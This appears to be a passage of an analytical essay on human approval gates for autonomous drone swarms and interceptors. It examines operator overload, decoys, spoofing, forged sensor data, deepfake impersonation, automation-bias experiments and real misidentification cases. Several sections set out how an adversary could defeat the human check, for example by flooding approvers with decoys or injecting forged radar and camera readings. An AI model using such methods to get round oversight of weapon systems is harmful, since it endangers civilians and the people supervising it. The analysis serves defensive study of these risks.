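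The volume has probably grown since then. Janes reported in August 2026 that a Ukrainian detection system trained on the Avengers Labs platform handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of targets in real time. A stream may contain many targets or none, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The Cipher Brief recommends protecting human reviewers by merging duplicate detections and limiting how many priority alerts each person receives in a given time. Merging duplicates seems an easy improvement as long as the software doesn't merge two different vehicles. Limiting alerts prevents overload, but it lets the software decide what a person never sees, and an enemy who knows how the software ranks targets could fill the list with decoys.

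### Letting software defend against mass attack

The Cipher Brief says that the designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone intended it to detect and destroy incoming drones without a human approving each intercept. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* says only that it uses image recognition to guide itself in the last phase of the flight. A drone could do this even if a person had chosen its target, so RUSI's account doesn't confirm that Octopus can choose its own targets.

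Other Ukrainian interceptors still require human approval. One is the system that automates 95 per cent of a Shahed interception. Its operator can also cancel an attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media. ArmyInform's *Ukrainian-made interceptor drones are already autonomously take down Shahed-type UAVs* (2026) reports that the technology has proved effective in combat in the Kharkiv region. Automating the flight greatly shortens the interaction time, so each operator can handle more targets, but the operator must still decide whether to approve each interception.

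Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that the case for dropping that answer is mostly arithmetic. If an operator needs ten seconds to select a target and approve an interception, they can approve 30 in five minutes. If 100 drones arrive in that time, 70 get no answer, and a gate that fails closed sends no interceptor against them. Four operators could handle 100 drones if the timing were perfect, but the attacker can send 200 the next night. The Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest one-way attack drones at $400, far less than it costs to train and pay an operator.

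Approval is also less useful here than in most attacks. An interceptor that destroys the wrong drone usually wastes a cheap aircraft, while one that never launches may let a warhead reach a block of flats. People can still decide where and when the interceptors may act, and restrict them to uncrewed aircraft. The main dangers are falling debris and a crewed aircraft that the software misclassifies as a drone, so the case for acting without approval is weaker near a busy airport than over an empty field at night.

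The reasoning for air defence does not carry over easily to strikes on people. In air defence, the attacker sets the pace, and a late answer can lead to the deaths of the people being defended. When an army looks for soldiers to attack, it usually sets its own pace, and a late answer usually means that a person who might have been a lawful target survives. A backlog of proposed strikes can therefore wait, or the army can propose fewer.

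People are also harder to identify as targets than drones are. An attack drone over a city at night is almost certainly hostile, but whether a person may be attacked can depend on whether they are fighting, wounded, surrendering or living there, and the answer can change within seconds. If the software makes the same mistake about 50 people, there is no approver to notice it after the first.

Supporters of wider delegation can reply that some strikes on people are urgent too. Soldiers about to be overrun don't control how much time they have, and they may die waiting for approval. This is the hardest case for the objection to wider delegation, but it justifies at most delegating the defence of a particular position for a short time, not sending a swarm to search a town for people to attack.

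A swarm should never be allowed to do more to people because its human approver is overloaded or the link is lost. Otherwise, an enemy who wants the swarm to hit civilians can bypass the approver by scattering decoys that generate too many requests to judge. Unanswered requests should expire, even though the enemy can then use decoys to delay the swarm's strikes.

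## Putting false evidence in front of the approver

A decoy can waste an approver's time, but it can also persuade them to say yes. An approver far from the target relies on evidence assembled by other people and machines. A camera or radar records something, a navigation receiver places it on a map, a radio link compresses it, software labels it, and a colleague may add a comment. An adversary who falsifies any of these can get a bad request past a careful and honest person, and the resulting approval will be valid.

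### Decoy drones over Ukraine

*Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, reports that Russia drew up a plan in late 2022 to launch armed drones together with dozens of unarmed decoys, some stuffed with foam or rags. By November 2024, one factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. Ukrainian air defence crews cannot tell them apart, because radar shows only a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A marksman who had shot down perhaps a dozen drones told the Associated Press that crews find out what a drone carried only after it falls.

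Decoys made up more than half of the drones in late 2024, according to that investigation, but the share seems to have fallen since. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, about 40 per cent of them decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for May 2026. Russia still included decoys in an attack of 433 drones on the night before 1 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

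The decoys are cheap. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and an armed Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, though *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) cites a CSIS estimate of $35,000 for the armed drone. On the night of 26 December 2025, Russia launched 519 drones, about 300 of them armed. At these prices, the other 219 would have added 2 to 6 per cent to the cost of the drones, but 73 per cent to the number of objects the defenders had to deal with.

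How much a defender spends on a decoy depends on the response. Interceptor drones start at about $2,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026), so a defender who uses one to destroy a decoy spends about as much as the attacker did. An air defence missile costs far more.

Knowing that many of the drones are harmless doesn't help the crews much. Suppose that 60 per cent are armed and an interceptor costs $2,000. Shooting at an unidentified drone is worthwhile if an armed one would do more than about $3,300 of damage. If only one in twenty were armed, the threshold would rise to $40,000, but a hit on a block of flats would easily exceed that too. So the crew is right to approve every interception, and the decoy still achieves its purpose.

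This reasoning fails when interceptors run short, because each one fired at a foam decoy cannot be used against an armed drone or a missile. Anokhin thinks that in Russia's largest attacks, exhausting the defences matters more to it than the drones' own hits. Only 4.8 per cent of the drones launched on the night of 26 December hit anything, but such attacks usually include missiles too.

Russia also exploits the way defenders set priorities. Ukrainians first saw a Shahed carrying a real air-to-air missile in late 2025, and Russia later began fitting mock-ups, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects many interceptor units to go after such an "important" target. The crews correctly identify a hostile drone, but the mock-up may lead them to intercept it before a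 more dangerous one.

### Wooden launchers and striped trucks

Both armies also use dummy weapons on the ground. Finabel (2025), a European army cooperation body, lists inflatable armoured vehicles and dummy artillery as common types. Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, show how a dummy can mislead a distant approver. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions, and that ships in the Black Sea had fired at least ten long-range Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. The missile count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicising a success.

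Nobody had tampered with the Russian video or the coordinates. A digital signature would have confirmed that the video was unaltered and came from a Russian drone. Protecting the data on its way to the approver therefore does nothing against a decoy in front of the camera.

Camouflage, by contrast, makes a real target hard to recognise. In 2026 Russian forces painted zebra stripes on trucks to confuse AI-guided drones. An image classifier learns from examples, few of which show striped trucks. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution" (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only until engineers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles.

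Fixing this by making the software less selective would be risky. The robotics expert De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers who train software to find military buses don't want it to start finding school buses.

A person who saw a striped truck would recognise it at once. The paint should therefore make little difference where a pilot watches the video throughout, which is still normal on this battlefield according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*. But in a swarm that requests approval only after its software has found a target, the striped truck never triggers a request, so the approver can correct false alarms but not missed targets.

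### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. False signals can give it a wrong position without triggering any alarm. In June 2013 a team led by Humphreys tested this on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with permission. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift off its route. The crew steered to correct the error, which took the real yacht off its route while the chart showed it returning. Each correction was good seamanship given what the chart showed, but after several of them the yacht was hundreds of metres from where the crew believed it was.

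A false position can mislead an approver in the same way. If a drone's receiver gives a position that is 300 metres off, the software may plot a vehicle in a village street as if it were in a neighbouring military depot. Both the video and the map would be genuine. An approver could still notice that the buildings in the video do not match those on the map, if the video shows enough of the surroundings and there is time to compare them.

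Most wartime spoofing targets the drone rather than a person. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reports the Institute for the Study of War's estimate of how many Russian drones Ukraine's electronic warfare (EW) brought down or diverted over two months. EW includes jamming as well as spoofing, so the share of drones that followed a false position is unknown. These drones mostly fly a programmed route, and Russia loses them without anyone having approved a mistake.

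Russia has responded with better antennas, which Anokhin counts among the reasons more drones hit their targets in 2025. It also now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Giving a drone a second way to find its position, independent of satellites, would help an approver too, because a disagreement between the two positions would be a warning that one is false.

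### Software that reports the wrong thing

An attacker who controls the software between the sensors and the screen can show operators false readings even when the sensors are accurate. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, did this at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The security analyst Ralph Langner found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges, so the operators would have seen a plant running normally. A later version interfered with the speed of the centrifuges, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand of them. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, so probably only a state could have carried out the operation.

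Much like the approver of a swarm, the operators of the Natanz enrichment plant supervised machines they could not see, through software that summarised thousands of readings. If an attacker changes a vehicle's label from "bus" to "troop carrier", an approver who sees only the label cannot tell.

Summaries can mislead even if nobody has tampered with them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four general-purpose AI models on 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated imitations. The pictures showed ordinary evidence from legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The models had to decide whether each picture was real, state their confidence from 1 to 7 and give reasons. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time at confidence 5 but only 29 per cent of the time at confidence 7, so an approver who relied on its confidence score would have trusted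 the less accurate answers more.

The written reasons were not much better. When GPT-5.1 judged a picture to be real, 96 per cent of its explanations used stock phrases that would fit almost any photograph, for example that the textures looked natural. A summary like this looks like the result of an inspection but gives the reader nothing to check. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

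### Orders from someone who isn't there

An approver also relies on colleagues. A commander may settle a doubtful case by calling to say that a village is empty or that headquarters has identified a vehicle. The authorisation gate checks the approver's credential but does not verify the caller's identity.

The most expensive well-documented impersonation of this kind was a fraud against a business. In early 2024 a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. The employee was reassured by a video call with what looked like that officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or $25 million, and learned the truth only after asking head office. It is not known how much the fraudsters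 spent.

The employee had looked for confirmation, as security training usually recommends. But the same fraudsters had produced everyone else on the call, so none of them was an independent witness. Contacting head office through a separate channel exposed the fraud only after the money had gone.

In a better-known military case, the impersonation failed. On 16 March 2022 hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their weapons on the website of a Ukrainian news channel. The video was crude, officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might come, and Zelensky replied by video the same day. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. The order was also out of character and addressed to a whole army, which had many other sources of news. A false remark about one vehicle, made to one approver with seconds to decide, would be much easier to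 believe.

### What a person can catch

People are most useful when a picture looks right but the situation in it makes no sense. One fake in the study by Tan and colleagues showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models judged it real with high confidence, but a participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food like that. About a fifth of the reasons people wrote down appealed to intuition and a similar share to everyday experience, while the models almost never used either.

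A military approver can ask similar questions, such as why a valuable rocket launcher would stand in the open for a day with no tracks leading to it. The approver can also check timing. If two reports place the same lorry six kilometres apart within two minutes, either it was driving at 180 kilometres per hour or more, or one of the reports is wrong. Software can do this calculation faster, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

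Good timing can also make a fake more convincing. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a fake on social media can disrupt operations. Network Rail's decision still seems sensible, because delaying some trains was a minor harm compared with sending one over a broken bridge, and the inspection provided evidence that did not depend on the image.

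Professional experience does not make people reliable at spotting generated images. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested whether 32 US intelligence analysts could tell real photographs of people from generated ones, with no time limit. They were right 72 per cent of the time. A 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images raised this by 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4).

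Most of the gain came from recognising real photographs as real, which matters because rejecting genuine evidence also does harm. The 136 untrained people in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected 36 per cent of the real pictures. They rejected about half of the real receipts, often because of creases that any crumpled paper would have. An approver who rejected genuine requests at the overall rate would stop about a third of the swarm's legitimate missions. An enemy might cause this just by letting a few fakes be discovered.

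### When person and software fail together

Adding a person to a classifier makes deception much harder only if the two make different mistakes. The chance that a fake gets past both is

*P*(both fooled) = *P*(software fooled) × *P*(approver fooled, given that the software was).

Suppose a decoy fools the software 80 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools both 40 per cent of the time. If it fools the person only when it also fools the software, the figure rises to 50 per cent, and the software adds nothing to the person's judgment.

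Tan and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. The table shows how many of the fakes people and models caught for each image-generating program.

| Image generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by the four models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
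| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% |

An adversary who chooses a better generator is therefore more likely to fool both people and models. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8 per cent of the images, most models were right and most people wrong on 10.4 per cent, and most of both were wrong on 15.2 per cent. Most people were therefore wrong on about 45 per cent of the images that most models got wrong, compared with only about 16 per cent of those that most models got right. These shares are rough, because each image had fewer than three human judgments on average.

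This affects the worked example of attack costs, in which *q* was the chance that the approver accepts a false request. A swarm's approver sees only the fakes that its software has already accepted, and those are harder to detect. *q* should therefore be higher than the 35 per cent of all fakes that people accepted in this study. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 lowers the attacker's cost for each success with false evidence from about 17 units to about 13.

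Checking with more software is a poor substitute for a different kind of evidence. Four models built by three different companies all missed the same 39 per cent of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors had been independent. Three specialised detectors did worse, and the best of them caught 9 per cent.

The study also differs from military work in ways that could make an approver better or worse at spotting fakes than its participants were. The participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, which an approver may not suspect. But they had no map, second sensor or colleague to consult. None of the pictures showed military vehicles or came from a drone or a satellite, so the percentages would not carry over directly.

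Poor picture quality can weaken both automated detection and the approver's own judgement. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a combination of five detectors that misjudged 106 of 2,000 images. These were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. Three of the five detectors look for fine traces that compression removes. Drones often have to compress video to send it over a narrow radio link, and this also removes detail the approver would otherwise see. An enemy who degrades the link without cutting it may therefore make a fake harder for both the detectors and the approver to spot.

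A second sensor helps most against a decoy that imitates only one property of the real thing. A wooden launcher may look real on camera but lack the heat of a running engine. If it fools the camera's software and the approver together 40 per cent of the time, and an independent heat sensor 20 per cent of the time, it fools all three 8 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes that the enemy has to deceive each sensor separately. But *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* describes tests that injected forged radar, radio and camera readings into the system's network. In all ten runs in which the supervisor was set to refuse, the software confirmed a threat that did not exist, and only the refusal prevented a mission. Unlike the scripted supervisor, a person would have looked at the evidence and seen three sensors in agreement.

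## Why operators approve what they should refuse

Approving a request is usually right when three sensors agree, so an approver who has seen hundreds of good requests may well approve a false one. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, such as a false label, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Expertise gives only limited protection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes from aviation incidents that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

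People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's sound advice in favour of their own judgment. The resulting wrong refusals help an attacker who only wants to stop the swarm, but an attacker who wants to misuse it needs the wrong approvals that automation bias produces.

### Why rare false requests get through

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are false. The table uses invented numbers to compare three people who might do the job.

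| Approver | False requests refused, out of 10 | Genuine requests refused, out of 990 | Correct decisions | Share of refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 99 | 90% | 8% |
| Relaxed | 6 | 20 | 97.6% | 23% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99% | No refusals |

The person who approves everything has the best record but provides no protection. The careful approver stops nine of the ten false requests, but 11 out of every 12 refusals are mistakes. Colleagues will notice the 99 delayed missions long before the nine prevented attacks, and they will probably press the approver to relax. Being this careful is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is easier to accept for a strike that could kill civilians than for sending a drone to look at a boat.

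The problem gets worse as false requests become rarer. If only one request in 1,000 were false, less than 1% of the careful approver's refusals would be correct.

People also get worse at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. An armed force that tests its approvers in exercises full of false requests may therefore overestimate the share they will catch in service.

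Habituation adds to this, because people respond less and less to a signal that keeps returning without consequences. In a brain-scanning study of computer security warnings, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. A habituated approver may approve requests without reading them, even if they don't trust the software.

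More reliable software can make approvers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An attacker can take advantage of this by waiting, because approvers will be less likely to refuse a false recommendation after months of correct ones than in the first week.

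### When the machine disagrees

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on this problem, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

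People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. These figures measure influence rather than error, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

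*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. There were 12 rounds and no deadline for the decision. The robot said it could be wrong, and it disagreed with participants at random half of the time.

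When the robot disagreed, the 135 people who took part in person reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 who took part online did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent at first to 54 per cent after a disagreement in person, and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below chance. Participants could have done better by ignoring the robot. They did show some judgment, since they were less likely to change a correct answer or to abandon the view that the people in the picture were civilians.

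Soldiers may be harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

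The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison is probably misleading. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind that the design would have produced. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right, got the same answer from the AI and kept theirs, which does not indicate distrust.

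The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was described as still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because they had randomised whether its advice was right. People who trust a system because of its test record may go on trusting it after an enemy has compromised it.

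Reversal rates of around 60 per cent and 8 per cent are hard to compare directly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the West Point figure appears to cover every easy round with wrong AI advice. Much of the gap still probably comes from what people could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown briefly. Participants who kept their answers had been about 66 per cent confident in them, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed them.

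A swarm's approver is often closer to the second situation, because the target is far away and the software controls most of what appears on the screen. The approver also normally sees the software's label before forming an opinion. In all three experiments, people had to commit to an answer first, which may have made them more resistant than a real approver.

In the worked example of attack costs, an approver who gave way as often as Holbrook's participants would raise the cost of misuse by only about half to three-quarters. If the approver gave way as rarely as the cadets did, stealing the credential would be cheaper than getting the approver to give way.

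### What a deadline does to checking

In her 2004 review *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Mary Cummings argued that people who receive a computer's solution tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and that urgency can make this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in fields such as air traffic control and military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

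Reading a label takes a second, while comparing it with the video, the map and the last patrol report might take a minute. An approver who has only ten seconds has to skip the comparison.

Experiments broadly support this, but trusting machines too much isn't the only cause of mistakes, because people in a hurry also make them without a machine to follow. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without a decision aid. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results as showing that time pressure affected performance in both conditions and that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

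Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft that more closely resembled a swarm approver's work. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* reports that Hermanns and Teubner found a similar effect with AI-generated answers. Under time pressure, people relied more on mental shortcuts and were worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, particularly when the task was complex or the AI gave unreliable advice.

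Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. If they did not answer in time, the next case began. They attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was plainly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was plainly wrong, and 60 per cent of the moral dilemmas, in which an attack might kill civilians but holding back might endanger allied troops. Only the type of case significantly affected how often they attacked.

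*Split-Second Decisions* reports a more hopeful result about deadlines. Military cadets and officers did the same kind of drone task, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI help made participants more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but a tighter deadline did not strengthen this effect, perhaps because people need little time to reject obviously wrong advice. Finding an error in a choice between several vehicles requires a search, which a deadline cuts short. An enemy who prepares a false request will try to make the error hard to find, so the less reassuring experiments are probably the better guide.

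The officers and cadets in Brussels also felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice or a shorter deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 when they decided alone and 69 with AI advice, and at 73 with the longer deadline and 71 with the shorter one. It is unclear whether someone who feels slightly less responsible also checks less.

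The way an AI's advice leans can matter as much as its accuracy. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) compared an AI that tended to recommend attacking with one that tended to recommend restraint, and found that the advice influenced what people did in morally difficult cases. An attacker who made a swarm's software recommend attacking slightly more often might therefore get more strikes approved without inventing any targets.

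*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* cites an experiment in which AI assistance helped military intelligence analysts make better assessments under time pressure and give probability estimates closer to those of experts. The assistance was of limited use when the information was ambiguous or contradictory. An enemy who plants false evidence will often leave analysts with such information.

### Military staff who distrust the machine

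The largest study of serving personnel found that they trusted AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Participants became less averse when the system explained its recommendations.

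This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a false request, because a person can distrust all machine advice equally and still be unable to tell which advice is wrong. Reluctance to approve risky strikes would still protect civilians to some extent, including from an attacker who wanted the swarm to hit a crowd.

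The finding is also hard to reconcile with reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, many of the resulting errors would have followed from policy, because an approver who correctly applies a permissive rule will approve bad strikes even without bias.

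In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed people simulated battlefield scenes, some with objects labelled by software, and asked whether they would shoot. The labels made no significant difference to their answers in fairly simple situations where they felt confident in what they saw. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, since people with good evidence of their own need a machine's opinion less.

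In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. No participant mentioned following the robot blindly. But people who defer to a machine seldom describe it that way, and some of Holbrook's participants would probably have explained their reversals as second thoughts.

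It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real approvers. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task was unlike real military target identification. Their participants were untrained, nobody told them whether their answers were right, and no real lives were at stake. They also call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often an air force officer would approve a false strike. The tendency to defer when your own evidence is poor is more likely to carry over, because it appears in quite different tasks.

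Cadets are a better match for military approvers, but they are not experienced operators. The West Point cadets answered a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The researchers compared the cadets' answers from 2025 with public answers from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They suspect that training explains the cadets' better results but cannot prove it. No one in these experiments had been awake for 20 hours or had answered the same kind of request every few minutes for weeks, so the experiments provide little evidence about fatigue or habituation.

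### Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

Three cases show how people approve the wrong attack in real operations. None involved a swarm, and nothing in the public record suggests that enemy deception caused any of them. An adversary would try to cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. According to the US Navy's investigation, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

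The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. The investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led people to distort the data without realising it. Kahn and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's findings clearly support the narrower claim that the system had the right data.

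The wrong approval aboard the Vincennes was the reverse of automation bias, because the captain relied on his colleagues' reports instead of the display. The reports agreed with one another and with what everyone feared, but anyone who checked the display would have seen that it contradicted them. An attacker who can make operators expect an attack may therefore not need to falsify the sensor data.

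On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the operators of an American Patriot air defence battery trusted their system too much and shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's automatic identification system gave no reply. The British inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms.

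On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but never ordered them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer may have believed that it would not fire without another human decision.

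Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the established practice of relying on the automated settings. The base-rate problem was extreme. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign with 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,500 sorties for each engagement. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny false-alarm rate was bound to show crews some friendly aircraft misidentified as threats. Yet the crews had strong reasons not to hesitate, because a real missile could have killed them.

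The Minab case is much less certain. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose software supports the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

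These statements are compatible. If the file on a building is years out of date, software can process it correctly and still recommend a school as a target. An approver who checks the recommendation against the same file will find that the two agree. Only fresh imagery or someone with local knowledge could reveal the mistake, and the reports of ignored warnings suggest that someone may have tried to point it out.

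The pace of the campaign may have contributed. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. We cannot tell from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and some targets may have been on a list for years. But the rate makes it important to learn how much of the checking was new. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* argues that human control requires enough time for people to apply their understanding deliberately, rather than merely ratify the system's conclusion.

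It is also unclear whether over-reliance, if it occurred, was an individual failing. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly separates the effect of decision aids on individual judgments from their effect on the number and speed of attacks. Replacing an overly trusting approver would not help much if the next one had the same files and deadline.

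### When people are right to overrule the machine

In the best-known case of a person rightly rejecting a warning, a Soviet early-warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

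Petrov's first reason rested on how a sensible enemy would begin a nuclear war, which was not in the satellite data. But this is a single case, and it does not show how often people get such decisions right.

Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that this understanding of context makes human judgment irreplaceable in ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to work out which from the child's behaviour and the circumstances. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

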